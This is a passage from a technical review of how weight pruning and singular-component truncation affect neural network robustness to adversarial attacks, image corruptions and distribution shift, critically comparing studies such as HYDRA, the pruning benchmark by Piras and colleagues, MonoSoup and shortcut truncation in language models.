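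One study trained ten copies each of four networks on unperturbed images: two small networks for MNIST, and a VGG-like network and a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. Each round of pruning deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the rest. The study then attacked the networks with FGSM, a randomised version of FGSM, and two methods that search for the smallest successful perturbation (DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack). Under these attacks, robustness rose as sparsity increased to a threshold, then fell beyond it.

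To see what happens beyond the threshold, Guo and colleagues tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks that were already available online:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average length of DeepFool perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

DeepFool needed a smaller perturbation to fool LeNet-300-100 after extreme pruning, although testing with FGSM alone would suggest that pruning had made the network more robust.

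Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed filters, layers or both from networks trained on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned the pruned networks for 200 epochs on natural images only, then attacked them with FGSM at the usual limit of 8/255. The table shows the change in accuracy under attack, in percentage points:

| Network | Filters removed | Layers removed | Both removed |
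|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | +3.68 | +3.20 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.64 | +1.44 | +1.05 |
| VGG16 | −2.21 | – | – |

Clean accuracy rose in six of the seven cases. With other rules for choosing which filters to remove, ResNet56's accuracy under attack rose by 3.0 to 4.3 points.

These gains started from low accuracy. Removing filters from ResNet56 raised its accuracy under attack from 21.6 to 25.3 percent, so the pruned network still misclassified about three quarters of the attacked images. FGSM takes only one step, so Piras and colleagues consider the evaluation potentially unreliable. When Goldblum and colleagues used a 20-step attack with the same limit, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 fell to zero. A stronger attack would probably have left both versions of ResNet56 with almost no robust accuracy.

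### Stronger attacks and heavier pruning

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) made a broader comparison in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, covering nine pruning methods and four networks, again without adversarial training. They repeatedly deleted half of the remaining weights or filters and retrained the network, until one sixty-fourth remained. They designed every attack for the specific pruned network being tested. One attack limited the change to each pixel, another the overall length of the perturbation, and a third the number of pixels changed.

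The table gives their results for ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after magnitude pruning of individual weights across the whole network. It shows the strongest setting of each attack:

| Weights removed | 0% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| Change to each pixel limited to 1/255 | 34.8% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
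| Overall length limited | 21.6% | 24.3% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| Number of changed pixels limited | 27.7% | 31.0% | 26.4% | 18.3% | 10.2% |

Removing half the weights raised accuracy by about 3 points under all three attacks. Removing 94 percent cut accuracy under attack by more than half, although clean accuracy stayed slightly higher than before pruning. The losses are much too large to be due to chance. The gains are less certain because the researchers attacked only 256 images, although they averaged the results over five training runs. At weaker settings, removing half the weights sometimes lowered robust accuracy by up to 1.3 points.

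Filter pruning gave a different result when the attack limited the perturbation's overall length. Even at high compression, some networks with whole filters removed were more robust than the full one. Choosing filters by magnitude worked better than choosing them at random when pruning was moderate, but worse when it was heavy. Merkle and colleagues do not explain this result. Randomly removing 94 percent of the filters also reduced clean accuracy from 86.3 to 80.4 percent.

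Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, offer an explanation for why robustness rises and then falls as pruning increases. They argue that moderate pruning makes a network more robust by lowering the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Extreme pruning leaves some rows or columns of a weight matrix with only zeros, which they say makes the matrix's condition number very large and the network less robust.

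One difficulty is that they treat the condition number of any matrix with a zero singular value as infinite, while the definition used here ignores zero singular values. Under their definition, removing a single neuron can make the condition number infinite, although it cannot raise the layer's spectral norm.

To keep highly pruned networks robust, they combine adversarial training with a penalty on the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm. In WideResNet-28-10, a large image network, the penalty had a clear effect on CIFAR-10. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks described earlier:

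| Weights removed | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| 95% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to better conditioning. However, doubling all the weights in a matrix changes the penalty but not the condition number, so smaller weights could also explain the gain. A comparison with a penalty that acts only on the condition number would help separate the two explanations.

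Their evidence that moderate sparsity helps is also hard to interpret. They report that accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 68.7 to 72.8 percent as sparsity increased from 0 to 90 percent, yet in their main results the same network design reached only 57.6 percent at 90 percent sparsity. The two experiments may have used different forms of adversarial training, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

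### Choosing weights with attacked images

Magnitude pruning assumes that small weights matter least, but some of them may be important for resisting attacks. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the network's performance on attacked images determine which weights to delete:

1. Train the full network on attacked images.
2. Give each weight an importance score proportional to its value, so that large weights start with the most important scores.
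3. Freeze the weights and train the scores on attacked images. The network uses only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, but every score keeps changing, so an excluded weight can return.
4. Delete the weights with the smallest final scores, removing the same share from each layer.
5. Train the remaining weights on attacked images, starting from their values in the full network.

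Robust accuracy depends heavily on the starting scores. When these were random, removing 90 percent of the weights gave lower robust accuracy than training an equally sparse network from scratch.

The table compares HYDRA with two alternatives for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. All the networks received adversarial training. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The full network scored 82.7 percent on clean images and 51.9 percent under attack.

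| Weights removed | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA | Sparse network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.8 / 47.7% | 80.5 / 49.5% | 74.7 / 45.6% |
| 95% | 76.7 / 45.2% | 78.9 / 48.7% | 71.5 / 42.3% |
| 99% | 63.2 / 34.1% | 73.2 / 41.7% | 34.4 / 24.6% |

HYDRA preserved robustness much better than magnitude pruning at extreme sparsity, but the pruned network was still less robust than the full one. Under AutoAttack, the full network scored 48.3 percent and the version that kept 5 percent of its weights scored 44.8 percent. The gap was about the same under projected gradient descent, so the comparison does not seem to depend on a weak attack.

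Pruning sometimes increased robustness. In a WideResNet trained to read house numbers from the SVHN dataset, HYDRA raised robust accuracy from 60.1 to 62.8 percent while deleting 90 percent of the weights. Removing whole filters was much more damaging. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of VGG16 by magnitude, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51 to 34.7 percent. HYDRA did only slightly better, at 38.0 percent.

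Small sparse networks trained from scratch also lost more robust accuracy than clean accuracy. With 75 percent of the weights missing, a network kept 92 percent of the full network's clean accuracy but only 74 percent of its robust accuracy. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, concluded instead that sparsity improves robustness. They credit both adversarial training and the weights that the sparse network inherits, so their result also depends on more than the number of weights.

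### Pruning without retraining

In one experiment, Sehwag and colleagues pruned a network without changing the remaining weights. They started with a VGG16 network trained on natural images, which had 95.0 percent clean accuracy and 0 percent robust accuracy, and used attacked images to select half of its weights for deletion. The pruned network had 43.5 percent robust accuracy, compared with 51.9 percent for a full network with adversarial training.

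Deleting weights can therefore make a network far more robust, even if the remaining weights stay fixed. But the search used attacked images to make millions of choices about which weights to keep, so it was a form of adversarial training. Deleting weights by magnitude uses no information about attacks, so it may not have a similar effect.

Jordao and Pedrini came closer to testing simple deletion by removing one filter at a time, without fine-tuning. About 80 percent of the filters produced some gain under FGSM when removed, if clean accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 1 point. Only 8 percent did with no loss of clean accuracy. These percentages count gains of any size. Removing single layers was less successful and never improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy.

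The retraining method also affected the gain. Fine-tuning the pruned ResNet56 gave the 3.68-point gain under FGSM reported above. Training the same smaller network from new random weights gave a gain of 3.64 points on one schedule but only 1.64 on another. This 2-point difference between schedules is more than half the gain credited to pruning.

### Testing the methods under one protocol

Piras and colleagues identified 26 methods designed to produce networks that are both pruned and robust. The original studies had tested only nine of them with AutoAttack. Eleven of the methods had usable code, and Piras and colleagues tested these with ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every test used AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

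Where a comparison was possible, the original papers reported robust accuracies 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the new tests did. The most likely cause is that the original attacks were weaker, though retraining the networks or slightly different sparsity levels may explain some of the difference. The difference is as large as many of the gains that studies attribute to pruning.

The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It includes the two most successful methods, HARP and FlyingBird, along with HYDRA and two forms of magnitude pruning:

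| Method | Full network | 90% of weights removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| Magnitude with LAMP | – | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |
| Magnitude | – | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |

HARP and FlyingBird both adjust how much they remove from each layer, and Piras and colleagues suggest this is why they succeed. FlyingBird also prunes during training and can restore weights it has deleted. LAMP is a rule that takes little compute and sets a different sparsity in each layer. Magnitude pruning with LAMP beat five of the ten specialised methods at 99 percent sparsity, although the researchers had trouble reproducing the published results for two of those five.

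Most of the pruned networks were less robust than the full networks they came from. Five of the methods prune after training and have a full network for comparison. On CIFAR-10, with 90 percent of the weights removed, nine of the ten pruned networks had lower robust accuracy than the original. The exception was HYDRA on VGG16, which gained 1 point. Results on SVHN were more evenly split, but several methods had no code for that dataset, so Piras and colleagues had to adapt them.

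The ranking also depends on perturbation size. Among the three leading methods for pruning individual weights, HARP was the most robust to small perturbations and HYDRA to large ones, while FlyingBird usually led only near the standard limit of 8/255. The benchmark accepts new submissions, but its published results do not cover vision transformers.

Feng and colleagues' later method would rank first in the benchmark if its results held up under the same protocol. They report 49.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack for VGG16 with 90 percent of its weights removed, compared with the benchmark's best result of 44.0 percent. They report 42.6 percent for HYDRA, close to the benchmark's 43.8 percent, so an easier test does not seem to explain their method's higher accuracy.

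### Certified robustness

A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe, so some researchers measure certified accuracy instead. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a calculation proves that no perturbation within the limit can change the prediction. One such calculation, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on the value each neuron could take.

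Sehwag and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 to do well on this test, with changes to each pixel limited to 2/255. Removing 90 percent of its weights raised certified accuracy from 45.5 percent to 46.9 percent with magnitude pruning and to 47.0 percent with HYDRA. Removing 99 percent lowered it to 34.6 percent with magnitude pruning and 39.4 percent with HYDRA. Certified accuracy followed the same pattern, rising slightly with moderate pruning and falling sharply with extreme pruning.

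A gain in certified accuracy may mean only that the network has become easier to analyse. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) finds that pruning generally improves certified robustness in ReLU networks and attributes this to tighter bounds. A ReLU is hard to analyse when its input could be either positive or negative, because the calculation must then approximate its output or consider each case separately. Pruning reduces this difficulty. The paper also finds sparse networks that match the unpruned ones in both clean and certified accuracy.

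Pruning can even tighten a bound while making the network more sensitive. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second, which is always zero. For x between −1 and 1, interval propagation treats the neurons as independent and gives output bounds of −1 and 1. Deleting the second neuron's outgoing weight narrows the bounds to 0 and 1, but the output now varies across that whole range.

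*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning alone never weakens a certified bound for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions. Such a proof needs a bound that deleting weights cannot worsen, such as one based on row sums or Frobenius norms. The proof would not work with the exact spectral norm, which rose after pruning in the 2 by 2 example. The guarantee also does not cover training after pruning, because weight updates can enlarge the norms again.

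In the study's simulated robot experiments, the benefits of pruning depended on the task. A hopping robot became more robust until about 40 percent of the weights were pruned, but beyond that, worse performance on the unperturbed task outweighed the benefit. A walking robot's robustness rose at first but collapsed beyond 50 percent, while a running robot, the half-cheetah, kept its normal performance up to about 70 percent. Random pruning occasionally made a robot more robust but often ruined its performance even without an attack.

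## Image corruptions and distribution shift

Heavy magnitude pruning usually makes image networks less accurate on corrupted images, and accuracy drops most when the corruption is random noise. Some other pruning methods have raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by a few points, but they train the network for much longer or in a different way. Truncating a fine-tuning update lowered an image model's accuracy under natural distribution shift, but it made language models rely less on misleading cues.

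### Noise does the most damage to pruned ImageNet networks

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and gradually deleted their smallest weights during training. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C. The table averages their results for 12 corruptions and separates three kinds of random noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) from the other nine:

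| Test images | Full network | 70% of weights removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Blur, weather and other corruptions | 52.9% | 50.8% | 47.8% |
| Random noise | 43.8% | 39.9% | 29.7% |

With 90 percent of its weights removed, the network lost about 4 points of accuracy on uncorrupted images, 14 on noise and 5 on the nine other corruptions. Pruning reduced accuracy most on impulse noise, from 42.2 to 25.3 percent. On corruptions other than noise, the pruned network was only slightly more fragile than its lower accuracy on uncorrupted images would suggest.

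This seems to conflict with the single-layer calculation, in which deleting weights reduces a layer's average response to random noise. But these networks kept training during pruning, so the remaining weights could have grown and later layers could have changed. Measuring each layer's gain in the full and pruned networks would show whether this happened.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. Accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.36 percent, a relative drop of 60 percent. The full network already misclassified almost every image, so this test is much weaker evidence than ImageNet-C.

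### The images that pruned networks forget

A small change in overall accuracy can hide larger changes on particular images. To find them, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 full networks and 30 pruned networks at each level of sparsity, then flagged each image for which the two groups' most common predictions differed. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 4.1 points, but they flagged 10.3 percent of the ImageNet test images.

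Many of these images were difficult to begin with. A full network classified 39.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 81.2 percent of the rest. To find out what made them difficult, the researchers asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected:

| Property of the image | Flagged images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label is wrong, or the image shows too little to confirm it | 20.1% | 8.9% |
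| Contains several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Belongs to a class that closely resembles others | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Shows a painting, sculpture or other abstract version of the object | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Is blurred, overlaid with text or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Some of the disagreements are therefore not real mistakes. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, either label is reasonable, but each ImageNet image has only one label. The flagged images were no more likely than the others to be corrupted. Forgetting difficult images and becoming sensitive to noise may be separate effects of pruning.

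The damage was also uneven across classes. The researchers tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had changed by a different amount from overall accuracy. This was true of 170 classes with 50 percent of the weights removed, 372 with 70 percent and 637 with 90 percent. With 30 percent removed, the test flagged 68 classes, but it would flag about 50 by chance, so this is weak evidence of uneven damage. Some classes improved relative to the average, but the losses were typically larger than the gains.

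Storing the weights as 8-bit integers affected only 119 to 144 classes, depending on the method. This agrees with the language-model experiments described earlier, in which moderate quantisation did less harm than pruning.

Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use much of their extra capacity to learn unusual examples. A test of overall accuracy can easily miss the loss of this ability after pruning. In their experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points but changed the most common prediction for 16 percent of the test images.

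### Pruning methods that helped on corrupted images

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that such losses come from the choice of pruning method and are not inevitable. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10, removing between 50 and 95 percent of the weights:

- Fine-tuning trains the full network for 160 epochs, deletes the smallest weights all at once, and trains the rest for another 40 epochs.
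- Gradual magnitude pruning deletes small weights throughout training, as in the ImageNet experiments above.
- Weight rewinding trains the network, deletes the smallest 20 percent of its weights, returns the others to their values from early in training, and trains again. It repeats this cycle until the network is sparse enough.
- Learning-rate rewinding follows the same cycle but lets the surviving weights keep their trained values. It restarts only the schedule that controls the size of the training steps.
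- Edge-popup leaves the network's random starting weights untrained and uses the training data to choose which of them to delete.
- Biprop works like edge-popup but also reduces each remaining weight to one of two values.

Weight rewinding comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The full network scored 95.1 percent on clean images and 73.7 percent on corrupted ones. The edge-popup and biprop figures are for the versions that remove the same share of weights from every layer.

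| Method | 80% of weights removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.6 / 73.6% | 94.1 / 71.5% | 93.4 / 68.0% |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 94.3 / 73.0% | 94.0 / 72.9% | 93.9 / 73.0% |
| Weight rewinding | 94.9 / 74.4% | 95.2 / 74.3% | 95.1 / 74.3% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6 / 75.7% | 95.6 / 76.1% | 95.7 / 75.6% |
| Edge-popup | 93.7 / 76.7% | 93.9 / 75.6% | 94.0 / 73.1% |
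| Biprop | 93.7 / 76.1% | 94.1 / 75.1% | 93.8 / 73.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 5.7 points at the highest sparsity, while learning-rate rewinding raised it by about 2 points at every sparsity level. Edge-popup raised it by 3 points at 80 percent sparsity, even though its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower than the full network's, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. By 95 percent sparsity, the gain had disappeared.

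We can learn little from edge-popup and biprop about deleting weights from a trained network. Both start from a network with random weights that cannot classify anything, so choosing which weights to delete is the only training it gets. Sehwag and colleagues found something similar when they used adversarial images to choose which weights to delete.

### Sensitivity to different frequencies

CIFAR-10-C contains a limited set of corruptions, and a method might do well on those by chance. Diffenderfer and colleagues therefore also added simple wave patterns to the test images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the error rate for each. A low-frequency wave changes slowly across the image, while a high-frequency wave alternates between neighbouring pixels.

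For Conv8, a small convolutional network, edge-popup and biprop lowered the error rate at almost every frequency when they removed 80 percent of the weights, in places by as much as 50 points. The two rewinding methods improved it mildly to moderately across much of the range. Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning raised the error rate at more frequencies than the other methods did, in some cases by 10 points.

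These results suggest that the differences between methods extend beyond the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They show where each network is sensitive, but not why. Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear why only certain pruning methods help.

The researchers also combined several pruned networks, using image frequencies to choose among them. They trained some on images with added Gaussian noise and others with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image. For each batch of 100 test images, their system compared the images' frequencies with those of the two kinds of training data, then used only the networks trained on the closer match.

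Six pruned WideResNet-18 networks combined in this way reached 92.75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 92.7 percent from averaging all six. With only two networks, selection raised accuracy more, from 90.8 to 91.8 percent. Selection relies on test images arriving in batches with similar corruptions, which may not happen in practice.

Training on altered images affected accuracy on corrupted images much more than pruning did. AugMix raised the accuracy of an unpruned ResNet-18 on these images from 73.7 to 89.2 percent. Removing 90 percent of the weights with learning-rate rewinding raised it further to 89.8 percent. Removing 95 percent with fine-tuning lowered it to 85.4 percent, so AugMix did not prevent the damage from a poor pruning method.

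### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the pruned network trained for longer. Learning-rate rewinding took about 2,080 epochs over 13 rounds of pruning to remove 95 percent of the weights, while the full network trained for 160 epochs. A fair comparison would give the full network the same number of epochs and the same learning-rate restarts.

Diffenderfer and colleagues tested part of this explanation by changing the fine-tuning method one step at a time, with 95 percent of the weights removed:

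| Version | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| One deletion, then longer fine-tuning | 70.9% |
| The same, with the learning rate restarted | 72.6% |
| Deletion split into four or more rounds | At least 75% |

Splitting the deletion into rounds brought the largest gain, but each round added 148 epochs of training. Going from four rounds to 13 seems to have added little, so the benefit probably does not keep growing with training time. However, the experiment does not show whether a full network would have improved as much with three or four more training cycles.

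The amount of spare capacity also matters. Gradual magnitude pruning lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by less than 1 point at 90 percent sparsity, but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions by about 7 points. ResNet-50's clean accuracy also fell much further than ResNet-18's. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so ResNet-50 probably had less capacity to spare.

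Work by Liebenwein and colleagues (2021) suggests that a better training method cannot fully make up for a lack of capacity. Diffenderfer and colleagues report that Liebenwein's team pruned ResNet-20, a small network, and found that it became less robust to corrupted CIFAR-10 images but kept its accuracy on clean ones. One of the pruning methods was learning-rate rewinding, which had helped the larger ResNet-18. The harm was greater in smaller networks and persisted when training included altered images.

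Averages can also hide differences between corruptions and between images. The pruned ImageNet networks would have looked worse on a benchmark with more noise and better on one with more blur. CIFAR-10 has few closely related classes, and Hooker and colleagues found that heavy pruning changed the most common prediction for only 2.2 percent of its test images. A gain in average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C may therefore not carry over to a task with many rare or similar classes.

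Removing whole layers may affect robustness differently. In *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization*, Jordao, de Araújo and colleagues (2023) removed layers from ResNet32 and ResNet56 and trained the shallower networks on CIFAR-10. In one version, they chose the layers before any training. They report that the shallower networks were more robust than the full ones when tested on corrupted images and on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of similar photographs.

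However, some of the shallower networks were also more accurate on ordinary test images, which could account for part of the gain. Removing layers before training also cannot erase anything the network has learned. The result is evidence about the best depth for CIFAR-10 and does not show that trained layers are safe to remove.

A more informative experiment would prune ResNet-50 on ImageNet by learning-rate rewinding, train an unpruned ResNet-50 for the same length of time, and compare the two networks on each corruption and class.

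### Truncating only what fine-tuning added

These experiments all delete weights, filters or layers and involve further training. The direct test of truncation would delete the minor singular components of a trained image network, leave everything else unchanged, and measure accuracy on ImageNet-C or under a natural shift.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, ran a similar test on fine-tuning updates. They used versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. They split each layer's update into singular components, deleted the smallest ones and added the rest to CLIP's original weights, without truncating those weights or retraining the model.

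Truncating the update substantially lowered accuracy on ImageNet and under distribution shift, even when the remaining components held 95 percent of the update's squared Frobenius norm. The tests under shift used five datasets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and a collection of sketches.

By contrast, when CLIP had been fine-tuned on 20 smaller tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or types of car, keeping only 5 percent of the components gave about the same average accuracy as the full update. Fine-tuning on ImageNet seems to spread what the model learns over many more directions.

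Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that the minor components contain information essential for robustness. But deleting them also lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself, so this information may be generally useful and no more important under distribution shift than without it.

### How MonoSoup reweights an update

MonoSoup, the method that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, keeps every component and changes the balance between large and small ones. It takes its name from model soups, which average the weights of many fine-tuned models. MonoSoup needs only one fine-tuned model and the original, and no data. It treats each layer as follows:

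1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and split the difference into singular components.
2. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ, and calculate k = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), rounded to a whole number. This "effective rank" is high when the singular values are similar in size.
3. Put the k largest components in a high-energy part H and the rest in a low-energy part L.
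4. Calculate ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)², which compares the largest component in L with the largest in H.
5. Calculate c, the Frobenius norm of L divided by that of the whole update.
6. Set the weight of the low-energy part to λ = ρ + (1 − ρ)c.
7. Add (1 − λ)H + λL to the original weights.

The low-energy part therefore keeps more of its strength when its components are nearly as large as the leading ones or together make up much of the update.

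Suppose an update has the same singular values as the 100 by 100 layer used earlier: 10, 5 and ninety-eight 1s. The effective rank is about 86, so the low-energy part contains 14 of the 1s. Then ρ is 0.01, c is 0.25 and λ is about 0.26. MonoSoup keeps 74 percent of the high-energy part and 26 percent of the low-energy part, whereas truncation would keep all of the first and none of the second.

MonoSoup thus shrinks both parts. In the example, the Frobenius norm of the update falls by 28 percent, which moves the model back towards its original weights. In ConvNeXt, another image network, the weight on the high-energy part averaged about 0.35 more than the weight on the low-energy part. Because the two weights sum to 1, they averaged about 0.68 and 0.32. The researchers emphasise the value of minor components, but their method reduced them by about two thirds in this network.

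Some of MonoSoup's benefit may come simply from moving back towards the original model. Wise-FT, an earlier method, does this by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights in the same proportion throughout the network. The table compares the two methods on four of the 70 fine-tuned CLIP models. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy on the five shifted sets. In the fixed-threshold version of MonoSoup, the high-energy part contains 80 percent of the update's squared Frobenius norm.

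| Fine-tuned model | Before | MonoSoup, automatic | MonoSoup, fixed threshold | Wise-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under shift | 78.1 / 50.7% | 78.2 / 50.9% | 78.3 / 51.6% | 78.1 / 51.5% |
| Worst under shift | 76.5 / 36.7% | 78.0 / 42.8% | 78.6 / 44.2% | 77.1 / 45.2% |
| Best on ImageNet | 80.4 / 48.0% | 80.3 / 48.9% | 80.0 / 50.0% | 78.7 / 49.1% |
| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0 / 38.6% | 77.4 / 45.2% | 77.8 / 46.5% | 78.0 / 45.8% |

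Both versions of MonoSoup improve accuracy under shift in all four models, usually with little or no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The largest gains are less impressive because fine-tuning had badly damaged two of the models. Before fine-tuning, the starting model scored 75.4 percent on ImageNet and 46.2 percent under shift. For the model that did worst under shift, deleting the entire fine-tuning update would therefore improve shifted accuracy more than MonoSoup did.

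Wise-FT is more accurate under shift than automatic MonoSoup in all four cases, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. However, its mixing proportion was chosen to maximize accuracy under shift, while automatic MonoSoup had no settings to choose. MonoSoup has the clearest advantage for the model that was best on ImageNet, where it preserves 1.6 points more ImageNet accuracy than Wise-FT and is 0.2 points less accurate under shift.

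Results are more favourable from another starting point, a CLIP model that scored 63.3 percent on ImageNet and 48.5 percent under shift before fine-tuning, and 78.1 and 46.7 percent afterwards. MonoSoup raised these scores to 78.9 and 53.1 percent, better under shift than both the original and the fine-tuned model. Wise-FT, which only combines old and new weights, reached 78.8 and 52.5 percent, so most of the improvement comes from that combination. MonoSoup also treats large and small components differently, which adds a little more.

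With only the high-energy part, the model's internal signals closely resembled those of the fine-tuned model, and the model had the same weaknesses under shift. With only the low-energy part, it stayed close to the original model and did better under shift but worse on ImageNet. We would expect this if the low-energy part is simply a small change to the weights, so the result does not prove that the low-energy part actively protects the model.

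Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found smaller gains in language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, then tested it on GSM-Plus, a set of altered and harder versions of school mathematics problems. MonoSoup raised the scores of three fine-tuned versions by 0.7 to 1.1 points. They also mention a gain of 9.2 points, but that is relative to the model before fine-tuning.

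The effect was larger when the language changed. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on English mathematics lowered its average score across eight languages from 32.6 to 30.6 percent, and MonoSoup then raised it to 33.8 percent. The biggest increase was in English, from 40.4 to 47.6 percent, so better transfer to unfamiliar languages explains only part of the improvement.

### Removing learned shortcuts

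Fine-tuning can also teach a model a shortcut, a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. For example, two questions with the same meaning often share many words, so a model may learn to count shared words instead of comparing meanings. It then fails on questions that share words but mean different things.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, used truncation to weaken such shortcuts. For each weight matrix in a fine-tuned model, they calculated the update from fine-tuning, kept only a fixed share of its singular components, starting with the largest, and added the result to the original weights without further training. Unlike MonoSoup, this method leaves the large components at full strength and removes the small ones completely.

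They tested three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks. In CivilComments, the model has to recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is any mention of an identity group. In the other three tasks (MNLI, FEVER and QQP), the shortcut is the overlap in wording between two texts. For each task, they compared accuracy on the examples where the shortcut works with accuracy on those where it fails. The table shows how much truncation reduced this gap, with the share of components kept in brackets:

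| Task | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20% kept) | 42% (20% kept) | 60% (5% kept) |
| MNLI | 41% (5% kept) | 23% (10% kept) | 45% (5% kept) |
| FEVER | 42% (20% kept) | 34% (15% kept) | 44% (10% kept) |
| QQP | 45% (5% kept) | 45% (5% kept) | 38% (5% kept) |

The gap narrowed in all 12 cases, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The abstract mentions reductions of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but the largest reduction in the table, 68 percent, is about threefold.

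Truncation can shrink the gap while only slightly improving accuracy where the shortcut fails. Suppose a model scores 90 percent where the shortcut works and 70 percent where it fails. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, its overall accuracy is 80 percent and its gap is 20 points. If truncation reduces the gap by 40 percent and lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, the scores become 84 and 72 percent. Accuracy rises by only 2 points where the shortcut fails and falls by 6 where it works. It would therefore help to see the accuracy on each kind of example as well as the gap.

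Sun and Troitskii describe the method as needing no group labels, which is true of the truncation but not of how they chose the share of components. For each case, they chose the share that reduced the gap most without lowering accuracy by 2 points or more, and measuring the gap requires knowing which examples the shortcut helps. Someone without those labels would have to use a fixed share and might see a smaller benefit.

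The researchers tested whether it mattered which components were kept. Keeping the smallest components, or a random selection, gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap on CivilComments than keeping the largest. So did LoRA, which trains a low-rank update from the start. They suggest that fine-tuning puts broadly useful patterns in the large components and weaker, less consistent ones in the small components, where truncation can remove them.

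Alternatively, truncation may mainly move the model back towards the weights it had before it learned the shortcut. The updates were far from low-rank, since about three quarters of the components were needed to account for 90 percent of the squared Frobenius norm. Even when truncation kept the largest 20 percent of components, it must therefore have removed at least roughly 30 percent of the squared norm.

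In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on film reviews in which every negative review, and no positive one, began with a special marker. On test reviews where the marker was uninformative, accuracy fell from 88 percent for the original model to 51 percent after fine-tuning. Keeping only 5 percent of the update's components raised it to 87 percent, but truncation did this by undoing almost all the fine-tuning. On CivilComments, the gap narrowed while accuracy stayed near the fine-tuned level, which suggests that truncation was more selective there.

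Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that their other results may mix the two effects in unknown proportions. A comparison with Wise-FT at the same accuracy would help separate the effects, since Wise-FT shrinks every component equally.
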